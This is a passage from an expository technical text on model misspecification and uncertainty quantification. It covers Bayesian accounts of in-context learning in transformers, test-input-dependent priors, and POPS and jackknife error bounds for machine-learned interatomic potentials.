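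### Priors that depend on the test input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, start from almost the same example as the always-black pixel, in which one feature is constant in training and varies later. They want a model to become less certain when this happens. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an unusual test input does not change the posterior over the weights, so they propose a prior that depends on the test input as well as the training inputs.

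For a yes-or-no label, the proposed prior contains a factor p(1 − p) for each input, where p is the predicted probability of "yes" at that input. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Adding a test input therefore makes weights that predict confidently at that input less plausible. Training data can easily outweigh one such factor where they are informative, but the factor is the only influence on a weight that they do not constrain.

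In a version of the one-weight example, let the log-odds of "yes" be a + wz, where a summarises the rest of the image. If z is zero in training and 3 in the test image, the formula makes every value of p equally likely. The average forecast is then exactly 1/2 whatever the value of a, so one bright corner pixel would stop the rest of the image from affecting the forecast. The method that Slavutsky and Blei use is an approximation that applies only to the last layer of the network, so it need not have so extreme an effect.

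With EmpCov, a network nearly ignores a feature that never varied in training, whereas with the prior of Slavutsky and Blei, its predictions become uncertain when that feature changes. Ignoring the feature is right if it is a speck of dust, but the predictions should be uncertain if, say, none of the patients in a drug trial took a second medicine and a new patient does. We cannot tell from the training data which case applies.

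To prepare their method for shifts, Slavutsky and Blei draw many small samples from the training data, some of which differ by chance from the whole. These samples can imitate a shift in which rare inputs become common, but none can contain a bright corner if no training image has one. Their experiments have the same limit. In the tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images were corrupted. The method was more accurate than three other methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data, but Slavutsky and Blei did not compare it with deep ensembles or test it on corruptions absent from training.

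## Pretrained transformers given unfamiliar prompts

Slavutsky and Blei prepared their method for shifts by drawing many small data sets from a large one. Language models also learn from many small data sets, because each document in their training text has its own subject and style. Most of these models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A trained transformer can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

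Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that the network is in effect doing Bayesian inference. A document usually keeps to one concept, so a network has to infer that concept from the earlier text to predict the later text well. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, which the network infers in the same way. To test this, they built a small artificial data set, and both transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of sequence network) learned in context on it.

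In this account, the posterior is over tasks, whereas in the last two sections it was over weights. Training produces a single setting of the weights, and the trained network responds to each prompt roughly like a Bayesian learner whose prior is the mixture of training tasks.

### Why training leads to Bayesian prediction

Suppose that every training sequence comes from one of two coins, with heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and that each coin produces half of the sequences. Of the sequences that start with a head, two thirds come from the 2/3 coin. The share of them with a second head is therefore

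2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

A network trained to minimise log loss learns to forecast a 5/9 probability of heads after one head, because a second head follows that often in the training data. Without being given explicit information about coins, the network makes the same forecast as a Bayesian learner who gives each coin a prior probability of one half.

*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) gives the general derivation. Let x be the prompt, y the item to predict, p the process that generates the training sequences and q the network's forecast. As in the earlier argument about maximum likelihood, the average log loss is a KL divergence plus a constant, so it is lowest when q equals p(y | x) on every prompt that occurs in training. If the process first draws a task and then draws examples from it, p(y | x) is the Bayesian model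 average over tasks. The network matches this average exactly if the data are unlimited, the network can represent p(y | x) and training finds the optimum.

Prior-data fitted networks use this in practice. Someone who wants Bayesian predictions under a certain prior generates artificial data sets from that prior and trains a transformer on them. The transformer then takes a real data set as its prompt and predicts in a single pass, without computing a posterior.

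Small transformers can come very close to this ideal. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested them on problems where the exact posterior is known and memorisation is impossible. They found that the transformers matched the posterior to within about a thousandth of a bit. In the regression experiments in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), tasks were drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians, and the transformer's errors were almost exactly those of the Bayesian posterior mean, whichever Gaussian the prompt's task came from.

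### Where the network fails as Bayes' rule does

If a long prompt comes from a task outside the training mixture, a network that imitates Bayes' rule should settle on the closest training task, as the learner with two wrong coins did.

Müller and colleagues tested the Bayesian account with small transformers trained on simple curves. They chose sets of curves small enough that they could calculate the posterior exactly, and gave each transformer up to 100 noisy points from one curve at a time.

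In one experiment, all the training curves were sine waves of the same frequency, shifted left or right by different amounts. When the prompt came from a wave of a different frequency, the network predicted a nearly flat line. The exact posterior also gave a nearly flat prediction, because no shift fitted the points well and an average over many shifted waves is flat.

In another experiment, every training curve had a single step, up or down, while the points in the prompt rose and then fell. An equal mixture of two step functions would have had the right average everywhere, but Bayes' rule gives both functions little weight because each misses a large part of the data. More data does not change this. This is Minka's distinction between averaging models and combining them. The exact posterior predicted a much flatter curve than the true one, and the network's prediction was close to the posterior's.

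A misspecified posterior can also generalise well. Müller and colleagues trained a network on sine waves and sloping straight lines, but no sloping waves. Given points from a slightly sloping wave, the network predicted a slightly sloping wave. So did the exact posterior, because it still gave weight to both waves and lines. For example, averaging a wave of height 0.2 equally with a line of slope m gives a wave of height 0.1 on a slope of m/2. An earlier study had suggested that transformers could not combine function classes in this way.

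### Where the network departs from it

That success should not last, because with more points the exact posterior for the sloping wave concentrates and its prediction gets worse. However, the network kept predicting a sloping wave. The prompt's length does not explain this, since the network had trained on data sets of up to 100 points.

Müller and colleagues describe this as an error in approximating the posterior, which it is. But the prompt came from a sloping wave, so the error kept the network's prediction closer in shape to the truth than the posterior's prediction was. The eight best networks in their search all made similar errors, predicting a larger wave than the posterior did as the slope increased. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the architecture.

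Ujváry and colleagues found the same tendency in small-scale experiments designed to look for it. On out-of-distribution prompts, their transformers were less likely than Bayes' rule to settle on a single component of the training mixture. They compare this to tempering and suggest that it may help when the implied model is misspecified. In the two-coin example, Bayes' rule forecasts 0.67 when heads lead tails by ten. If tempering reduced the weight of each toss to a tenth, the odds would be 2 to 1 and the forecast 0.56, which is much closer to the correct 0.5 if the coin is fair.

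Such departures raise the training loss more on some prompts than on others. *A Research Question* points out that a longer prompt from an unfamiliar source has a lower probability under the training distribution, so training determines less and less about how the network should continue it. In the two-coin example, 100 tosses of a fair coin nearly always give between 40 and 60 heads, and so do about 10% of the training sequences. A network that continued those sequences in a non-Bayesian way would have a higher training loss. In 1,000 tosses, a fair coin nearly always gives between 468 and 532 heads, but fewer than one training sequence in 10¹⁷ does. The network will never see such a sequence in training, so its forecasts there depend on how it extrapolates from other sequences.

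In another experiment, Müller and colleagues tested the network trained on step functions with data sets that were less and less probable under the training mixture. Its predictions stayed close to the posterior at first, but as the data became less probable, they turned into nearest-neighbour predictions, which repeat the output of the closest example in the prompt. The exact posterior was well defined for all these data sets, but the network had almost never trained on anything like the improbable ones.

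The cause of this change is closer to a shortage of data. A misspecified task mixture does not explain it, because Bayes' rule with the same mixture would have predicted a different result.

A network can also fail because its architecture cannot represent the posterior's predictions. Müller and colleagues used transformers that ignore the order of their examples and cannot count identical ones. They trained one on coins whose probability of heads ranged from 0.01 to 0.99. After one head, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss should be about 0.66, and after ten heads about 0.91. The network's prediction stayed the same however many heads it was shown. The misspecification here is in the network itself, since no setting of its weights gives the right predictions, and it causes errors even on prompts like those in training.

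### Prompts with no posterior at all

Some prompts are impossible under the training distribution. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a completion as

p(prompt and completion) / p(prompt),

which is 0/0 if the prompt has probability zero. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, studied what networks do in this case.

In one experiment by Mészáros and colleagues, the training strings, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, follow two rules. They have as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first. The network then gets the prompt bbaab, which breaks the second rule. The network can still satisfy the first rule by adding one a, which gives bbaaba. They call it rule extrapolation when the network keeps to one rule after the prompt has broken the other.

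Researchers trained five kinds of network on six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. The table shows how often two of these networks followed one rule when the other was broken, compared with a model that picks every token at random.

| Training strings | Rule still possible to follow | Random | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | equally many a's and b's | 15% | 38% | 66% |
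| a's, then b's, then c's, equally many of each | equal numbers of all three | 0.3% | 7% | 19% |
| nested brackets and parentheses | brackets paired and nested | 13% | 54% | 98% |
| paired brackets and parentheses, nested or not | brackets paired | 13% | 100% | 98% |
| b first, even number of a's | even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 45% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 7% |

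These figures are the highest accuracy measured for each network, averaged over five runs. On the first four languages, the transformer did far better than chance on prompts for which its training distribution defines no answer. On the last two, it did worse than chance on both these prompts and familiar ones. Both languages require telling odd numbers from even ones, which is known to be hard for transformers. Those two results are therefore weak evidence about extrapolation.

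Performance on familiar data did not predict which network would extrapolate better, which is a case of underspecification. On the first language, the transformer and the LSTM both balanced the letters perfectly on normal prompts. The transformer extrapolated much better, even though its test loss was slightly higher (0.022 against 0.019).

The training strings don't determine how to complete bbaab, because two programs that agree on every training string would complete it differently. One balances the letters of the whole string, so it would add an a. The other starts afresh whenever an a follows a b, so it would treat the last three letters, aab, as the start of a new string and add a b to make aabb.

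Ujváry and colleagues confirm that transformers can generalise compositionally when the posterior is undefined. They conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference "using only the training data" can explain this. A companion abstract, *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, hypothesises that transformers learn general algorithms instead of only fitting the training mixture.

The qualification "using only the training data" is needed because Mészáros and colleagues also propose an account that is Bayesian in a wider sense. Their ideal learner considers every computable program that assigns probabilities to the next token after any prompt, including prompts that have probability zero under the training distribution. A program whose shortest description is K bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, and the training data then update the weights. To complete a prompt, the learner averages the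 programs' predictions using these weights. The prompt does not change the weights, so a prompt with probability zero causes no problem. However much training data there is, it cannot distinguish between programs that fit it equally well, so the prior decides among them, favouring the shorter ones.

Nobody can compute this average, and Mészáros and colleagues offer it as a standard for what a rational network should do. They found some support for a preference for simplicity when they tracked a transformer as it trained on the first language. It learned to put the a's before the b's, which they consider the simpler rule, before it learned to match their numbers. But balancing the whole string does not obviously take a shorter program than starting afresh, so the theory does not clearly predict the 66%.

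### What changes with the number of training tasks

Regression lets researchers compare a network with two Bayesian learners at once. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues defined a task as a list of eight coefficients, w. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs x and an output equal to w·x plus noise with variance 0.25. They drew M tasks at random from a Gaussian distribution, trained transformers only on prompts from those tasks, and tested them on new tasks from the same distribution.

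One of the two Bayesian learners has the M training tasks as its prior. It averages their coefficients, giving each task a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of the task's squared errors on the examples so far) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the noise variance. This learner has the lowest possible training loss. Its model is misspecified for a new task, and with enough examples it settles on the training task that fits best. The other learner's prior is the whole Gaussian distribution. Its predictions are those of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and it can learn any task.

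With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed almost exactly like the first learner, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. Misspecification explains this result very well.

With more training tasks, the network began to do better than the first learner on new tasks. By 32,768 tasks it was nearly as good as ridge regression, but the first learner was not. By a rough calculation, predicting with the nearest of the 32,768 training tasks typically adds about 0.8 to the squared error on a new task, while ridge regression after 15 examples adds only about 0.3.

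Raventós and colleagues expected that more training on the same tasks would make a network more like the first learner. It did with up to 16,384 tasks. With 32,768 or more, further training made the network more like ridge regression, even though a lower training loss was possible. The threshold between those two numbers rose only about fourfold, to roughly 2¹⁶ tasks, when they increased the number of coefficients from 8 to 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

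They checked two simpler explanations. The first was that the network had blurred the training tasks together because there were too many to tell apart. They gave the first learner a similarly blurred prior, with a small Gaussian around each training task and the best possible amount of blur, but the network still did better. The second was that the network had not trained for long enough. They trained a smaller network for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

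In their terms, the network above the threshold is not Bayesian with respect to the training distribution. They suspect that something in training implicitly favors simpler solutions. In line with this, stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, though it also made the networks less accurate.

### Memorising and generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned that suspicion into a quantitative model. They call the two learners the memorising and the generalising predictor, and treat training itself as Bayesian inference about which of them to use. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

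γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate from the compressed size of the code and data needed to run each one. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so K_M grows with the number of tasks. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the behaviour of trained networks. The predicted output is the average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

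At the start of training, the complexity term dominates, so the network behaves like the simpler, generalising predictor. The loss term grows with training, so the network eventually behaves like the memorising predictor if that predictor has a lower loss. With few tasks, this change happens almost at once. With an intermediate number, the network first handles new tasks well and later loses the ability. With many tasks, the change may come too late to observe.

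They tested the model on regression, a classification problem, and a version of the coin problem with urns containing several kinds of ball. With three fitted constants for each combination of settings, it predicted the networks' outputs very well, accounting for 97% of the variance on average in regression. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorisation takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

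As training continues, a network in the intermediate range comes closer to the Bayesian ideal for its training distribution by narrowing its implied prior to the tasks it has seen. This leaves the prior misspecified for new tasks, so the network fails on them. Wider networks memorised more readily.

The two groups disagree about what happens with many tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues is not permanent. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both predictors during training, but faster towards the memorising one, and they expect it to memorise if trained long enough. These runs do not test the threshold directly, because Raventós and colleagues found it at 16,384 to 32,768 tasks. A run long enough to settle the matter might be impractical.

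### A wrong theory or a broader prior

These results could mean that the Bayesian account holds on familiar prompts and is wrong elsewhere, or that the network has learned a prior that covers more than the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues favour the second reading. They say that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions, and that the generalising predictor is Bayesian with respect to the distribution the training tasks came from.

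For regression, the second reading has good support. Ridge regression is the optimal predictor under a Gaussian prior over tasks, and the networks matched it closely on tasks they had never seen. When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution instead, the networks matched the optimal predictor for that prior. The first reading does not explain why networks that depart from the training mixture should match these particular predictors.

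A broader prior might also explain the incomplete collapse. Given a prompt of 55 heads and 45 tails, a memorising predictor whose prior contains only the 1/3 and 2/3 coins forecasts heads with probability 0.67, while a generalising predictor with a flat prior over all coins forecasts 56/102, or 0.55. A network that weighted the two equally would forecast 0.61 and look like a Bayesian learner that had not quite collapsed. This is only a possible explanation of Ujváry and colleagues' findings. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to prompts from training tasks, and list extending it to unfamiliar prompts as future work.

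The second reading can explain too much, because for any single set of forecasts, one can usually find a prior that would produce it. To make a definite claim, its supporters have to name the prior beforehand or derive it from something measurable, as Wurgaft and colleagues do with compression. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) suggests that the prior for language may instead come from networks recombining operations that occur throughout ordinary text, so that the possible tasks include combinations that never occurred in training.

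A prior cannot explain behaviour that changes from one network to the next. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks on a trivial problem with two inputs, 0 and 1, each labelled with its own value. All 100 were right about both inputs, but their predictions between 0 and 1 varied widely with the random starting point. Adding a little noise to the training inputs made the networks agree much more, because inputs between 0 and 1 then occurred in training. Saying that each network trained without noise has its own broad prior would describe the differences without explaining them.

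One test can reject many priors at once. Before the first toss, the learner who knows the two coins forecasts heads with probability 1/2. After one toss the forecast becomes 5/9 or 4/9, which average to 1/2. When the order of the data carries no information, every Bayesian learner's next forecast equals its current one on average, whatever its prior. This is called the martingale property, and it holds because a learner that expected its forecast to rise after the next toss should already have a higher forecast.

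*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* applied checks based on this property to large language models and found violations in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. The paper concludes that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

That is strong evidence against any account in which the model treats the examples as interchangeable. It is weaker evidence against a prior that includes sources whose behaviour changes over time, as most sources of text do. For example, a learner who suspects that heads and tails alternate may reasonably make different forecasts for the next two tosses. Xie and colleagues found that the order of examples affected predictions even on the artificial data they built to demonstrate implicit Bayesian inference.

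### From small transformers to large language models

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports more favourable results for large models. It compares their forecasts with Bayesian updating as results from a biased coin accumulate in the prompt. The models often started from poorly calibrated priors, but their updates were broadly Bayesian. A bad forecast after a few tosses would then be a case of prior misspecification, which more examples correct. These results are consistent with the failed martingale checks, since broadly Bayesian updates can still break an exact rule.

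Neither result shows how a large model handles a truly unfamiliar task. In the small experiments, the researchers wrote down the list of training tasks, so they knew which prompts lay outside it and could calculate what Bayes' rule would predict. No such list exists for a language model. Mészáros and colleagues note that it is hard even to define "out of distribution" for complex real data. Wei (2025), in *Bayes-filtered transformers*, treats identifying the prior that a trained transformer has internalised as an open problem, even for simple transformers.

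Raventós and colleagues are similarly cautious. Their threshold was modest compared with the number of possible tasks, which they think may mean that language models can solve many tasks quite unlike their training text. But they say it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure its diversity. In their regression experiments, networks below the threshold got worse at new tasks when trained on more data from the same tasks, so the amount of text alone would not show which side of the threshold a language model is on.

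The same model could behave in both ways, depending on the kind of task. Its training text contains many different tasks of some kinds, such as continuing a list, and perhaps only a few of others, such as converting between two obscure file formats. If the regression results carry over, the model would learn a new task of the first kind from the prompt, but on a new task of the second kind its predictions would shift towards those for the nearest task it had memorised.

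## Why error bars shrink around wrong predictions in scientific regression

Physicists and engineers often fit a fast formula to the output of a slow simulation. Nobody can write down the true process for a language model, but here the true process is the simulation. This makes the problem M-complete, so researchers can check the formula against the simulation at any input. These checks show that the error bars from Bayesian regression can be far too small.

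### More data, same error

Take again the straight line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1. The data contain no noise, but a learner who assumes Gaussian noise will treat the line's misses as noise and estimate a standard deviation of √(1/180), or about 0.075. With a flat prior and n observations spread evenly over the range, the posterior standard deviation of the line's height at x is

0.075 × √[(1 + 12(x − ½)²) / n].

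At x = 2 the square root is √(28/n), which gives the following values:

| Observations between 0 and 1 | Prediction at x = 2 | Standard deviation from the parameters | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1.83 | 0.039 | 2.17 |
| 10,000 | 1.83 | 0.004 | 2.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.83 | 0.0004 | 2.17 |

With 10,000 observations, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.0039, so the true value of 4 is about 550 standard deviations away. Adding the assumed noise widens the 95% interval for a new observation to between 1.69 and 1.98, still far from 4. The sandwich correction described earlier raises the 0.0039 to 0.0049, but as n grows, the corrected value shrinks at the same rate as the uncorrected one.

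The standard deviation measures only how precisely the data determine the best line, so it shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but the best line's distance from the curve stays the same.

The same thing happens with noisy data. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* fits a straight line to 15, 50 and then 250 points scattered around a sine wave, and the credible band tightens around the wrong line. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) calls the resulting predictions "simultaneously high-confidence and incorrect".

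### An early warning about neural networks

Cervera and colleagues (2021) showed this in neural network regression with the wrong noise model. Their data had two likely outcomes at each input, as in the earlier lane-splitting example.

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's limited knowledge. Cervera and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, which concerns which member of the model class is closest to the truth, and model uncertainty, which concerns whether the class contains the truth. A posterior over the weights covers only approximation uncertainty.

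They trained a Bayesian neural network that assumed Gaussian noise of constant variance. Over the range of the training inputs, its epistemic uncertainty vanished, because the data had determined the mean of the two outcomes, even though neither outcome was near that mean. An ordinary network that also learned the variance got it right but still predicted the midpoint. A normalising flow, a type of model that can represent distributions of almost any shape, found both outcomes.

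Outside the training range, however, even the flow's uncertainty was arbitrary, because the training loss depends only on training inputs. A richer model class can therefore fix the error bars on familiar inputs and leave them unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

### Formulas fitted to quantum calculations

Vanishing error bars are a practical problem in the simulation of materials. An interatomic potential is a formula that gives the energy of a group of atoms, and the force on each atom, from their positions. Quantum-mechanical calculations, usually density functional theory (DFT), are more accurate but too slow for large simulations. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a flexible formula fitted to thousands of DFT results.

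Many of these potentials are linear models. The energy is a weighted sum of features that describe the neighbourhood of each atom, and training finds the weights. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, list three conditions that commonly hold in this work:

- The data have almost no noise, because repeating a DFT calculation gives almost exactly the same answer.
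- No single set of weights reproduces all the data.
- There are many more data points than weights.

The second condition is partly the researchers' choice. Simmons, Swinburne and colleagues explain in *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) that one popular family of these models, the atomic cluster expansion (ACE), could describe an atom's surroundings completely if its terms could involve any number of atoms at once. To limit computation, researchers usually stop at terms with three to five atoms.

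Under these conditions, nearly all of the remaining error comes from misspecification, which the Bayesian posterior over the weights leaves out. Estimating the error of each energy separately is not enough for most purposes. For example, the energy needed to create a defect in a crystal is the difference between the energies of two very similar simulations, whose errors partly cancel. Swinburne and Perez therefore want a distribution over the weights, so that a researcher can draw several sets of weights, repeat the whole simulation with each, and see how much the final answer varies.

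### One fit for every training point

Ordinary Bayesian inference minimises the average loss of the individual models instead of the loss of their averaged prediction, and the difference becomes very large when the data have almost no noise. If observations of y = x² had noise with a known standard deviation of 0.001, the best line would have an average log loss about 2,800 nats higher than a perfect forecast. This gap would grow without limit as the noise went to zero.

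A distribution over lines can reduce the excess to a few nats only if it gives some probability to lines through each training point. Swinburne and Perez prove a general version of this condition. If the model is misspecified, no single parameter setting matches every point, so a distribution that meets the condition must keep a minimum width however much data there is.

Their method is called POPS regression, after the "pointwise optimal parameter sets" that match one training point exactly. For a linear model it works as follows:

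1. Fit the model to all the data by least squares.
2. For each training point, find the parameters that match that point exactly and otherwise have the lowest possible loss on the whole data set.
3. Find the main directions in which these parameter settings vary, and draw the smallest box along those directions that contains them all.
4. Sample parameters uniformly from the box. The highest and lowest predictions of the sampled models are the bounds.

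Step 2 has a simple formula. Let θ̂ be the least-squares parameters, f the features of the training point, r the amount by which the least-squares fit misses it, and A the inverse of the average of ffᵀ over the training data. The matching parameters are

θ̂ + (r/h) A f, where h = fᵀA f.

The number h is the point's leverage, which is high for unusual inputs. Because of this formula, the method takes only about twice as long as ordinary Bayesian ridge regression.

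Swinburne and Perez first tried using the matching parameters without the box, but the resulting spread was smaller than the typical test error. The box gives wider bounds. In a test on a tungsten potential with 1,596 weights, the share of held-out points outside these bounds fell from 2% to 0.2% as the number of training points per weight increased.

### The box around the line

Swinburne and Perez do not discuss the line fitted to x² between 0 and 1, but their formula is easy to apply to it. By symmetry, the main directions are the line's slope and its height at x = ½. The least-squares line has a slope of 1 and a height of 1/3. The lines that match the training points give a box with

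- heights from 0.25 to 0.375, and
- slopes from 0.75 to 1.25.

The point x = 2 is 1.5 units from the middle of the training range, so the lowest prediction there is 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.375 and the highest is 0.375 + 1.5 × 1.25 = 2.25. This range is much wider than the Bayesian one and does not shrink with more data, but it still does not include the true value of 4.

The bounds contain the whole curve between 0 and 1. Their upper edge meets the curve at x = 1, but the edge has a slope of 1.25 there and the curve has a slope of 2, so the curve leaves the bounds as soon as x exceeds 1. The box reflects how much the line has to change to match the training points, and none of those points shows how steep the curve becomes at larger x.

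Adding a single observation at x = 2 to the 10,000 between 0 and 1 raises the least-squares prediction there by only about 0.006, and the Bayesian standard deviation stays near 0.004. But POPS now includes a line that passes exactly through the new point, so its upper bound at x = 2 rises to 4. The relevant variation has to appear in the training data, though it can be very rare.

Swinburne and Perez acknowledge that their method assumes no strong extrapolation. They have not found this to be a problem in practice, because the method tends to overestimate uncertainty where training data are sparse. They still recommend a separate check for inputs unlike the training data.

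### Tungsten

Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues tested POPS on material properties that were not in the training data in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025). They fitted a linear potential for tungsten to 7,000 energies and 122,853 force components from DFT, and drew 500 potentials from the box. On test data from the same source, the DFT value fell outside the range of the 500 predictions for 2.1% of energies and 3.3% of forces.

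They then used the potentials to calculate:

- the energy, volume and stiffness of 13 crystal structures, and the energy along four paths between structures;
- the vibrations of the normal crystal;
- the energies of 11 surfaces and of five defects in which an extra atom is squeezed into the crystal (interstitials);
- the energy barrier that an atom must cross to jump into a neighbouring empty site.

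In every case the range contained the DFT value, even where the least-squares potential was clearly wrong. For example, the least-squares potential put the barrier about 0.5 electronvolts (eV) too high and overestimated the high vibration frequencies.

The bounds were wide, which made this easier. The actual error averaged 16% of the range's width for interstitials and less than 5% for surfaces. Perez and colleagues had also used training data that an algorithm had generated to be as varied as possible. The crystal defects were not in that data, but many of their atomic neighbourhoods probably resembled some that were. That makes the test more like the line with one observation at x = 2 than the line without it.

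The same paper reports a preliminary test on MACE-MPA-0, a neural network potential that covers most of the periodic table. POPS needs a linear model, so Perez and colleagues kept the network fixed and fitted a linear correction to its predicted energies, using the 256 features the network computes for each atom. They fitted the correction to half of a large database of materials and tested it on the other half, where 1% of the energies fell outside the bounds. But the network had been trained on that database, so this result does not show how well the bounds would work on unfamiliar materials.

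### Bounds that are too wide or in the wrong place

Researchers have begun to use POPS in other calculations. For example, *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026) uses it to estimate the uncertainty in the rates of rare events.

The box can be too wide and include unphysical potentials, including some in which an aluminium crystal would be unstable. Simmons and colleagues therefore require every matching fit to give a stable crystal, and then discard any sample from the box that does not. With a small model of 91 parameters, only 7.2% of samples passed, so most of the box was unphysical even though every fit used to define it gave a stable crystal. They also fitted the last layer of a neural network potential with its elastic constants held within 1% of experimental values. This greatly narrowed the uncertainty about those constants but hardly changed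 the predicted barriers for moving defects.

All these bounds measure the distance from DFT, which is itself an approximation. In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out that errors in the quantum calculations are often the main reason predictions disagree with experiments. They trained potentials on several kinds of quantum calculation and used experimental data to calibrate the spread of their predictions. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) notes that the field still has no established practice of publishing validated uncertainty estimates with every model.

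The most demanding comparison so far is Kermode's (2026) *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*. He fitted a small potential (223 coefficients) and a large one (5,476) to the same silicon data, and compared POPS with the Bayesian posterior, widened to match errors on held-out data, and with a jackknife, which measures how far the coefficients move when each training configuration is left out in turn. The jackknife is a form of the sandwich estimator, so its error bars also shrink as data accumulate, and Kermode widened them about sixfold to match held-out errors.

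He checked each method's 95% intervals on 20 properties of silicon, such as stiffness and defect energies. He also refitted the potentials on training data without cracks or screw dislocations (a type of crystal defect), then tested 90% regions for the forces on atoms in structures that had them.

| Method | Properties covered, small / large potential | Forces covered in left-out structures, small / large potential |
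|---|---|---|
| Widened posterior | 15 / 12 of 20 | 58% / 46% |
| POPS | 15 / 17 of 20 | 89% / 59% |
| Widened jackknife | 17 / 15 of 20 | 76% / 91% |

Widening the posterior was not enough, because the widened posterior was too wide for some properties and too narrow for others. POPS and the jackknife did about equally well on the properties, but neither was reliable on the left-out structures for both potentials.

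Kermode also found that the POPS box depends on technical choices. The formula for the matching parameters divides by the leverage, so a training point with almost no leverage can stretch the box enormously. When he used every training point, the energies that the potentials in the box predicted for ordinary silicon differed by billions of electronvolts per atom. The standard software avoids this by using only the half of the points with the most leverage. Even then, the width of the box for the small potential varied by a factor of about 60 with the strength of the regularisation. The box also depends on the choice of coordinates. For the line fitted to x², a box based on the slope and the height at x = 0, instead of the height at x = ½, would give a range of about 1.2 to 2.5 at x = 2.

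For the three interstitial defects, the true energies lay outside every method's 95% interval. The small potential's predictions were 1.2 to 1.7 eV too low, and the large one's were 0.4 to 0.6 eV too low. Kermode traced this to the training data. Every training example of a defect was a snapshot of a hot crystal with its atoms in motion, but the properties he tested were for atoms at rest. The error changed steadily with temperature, and all the snapshots shared this trend, so leaving one out barely affected the fit.

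The line has the same problem. If we apply the jackknife to it and widen the resulting interval to match the errors on held-out points between x = 0 and x = 1, the 95% interval at x = 2 runs from about 1.2 to 2.5. The held-out points come from the same range as the training points, so their errors don't reflect the larger error outside that range.

Kermode estimated the missing error by extending the temperature trend in the training data down to atoms at rest. This predicted that the interstitial energies would be too low by 1.58 eV for the small potential and 0.38 eV for the large one, close to the actual errors. Adding these estimates, and similar ones for missing atoms, to the jackknife's error bars raised its coverage to 20 and 18 of the 20 properties, respectively. However, he devised the correction after seeing the failures, and the trend for missing atoms was much less certain. He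 suggests the simpler remedy of including defects at rest or at low temperature in the training data.

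## How to tell misspecification from other causes of failure

Kermode could trace the errors in his silicon potentials to the temperature of the training crystals because he had the correct energies for atoms at rest from DFT. People who use a learned model on unfamiliar inputs usually have no correct answers to compare with, and several causes can produce the same bad predictions.

### Rival causes

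In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study training procedures that could return many predictors, all equally good on new data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

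The random seed accounts for only a small part of the failure on pixelated photographs. The average network lost 56 points, while changing the seed typically moved the result by two or three. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative, since trying new seeds does not reveal every predictor that training could produce. Still, something common to the 50 networks must explain most of the loss. A larger network first trained on 300 million other images scored 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, but it had both more capacity and more data, so the comparison doesn't show which helped.

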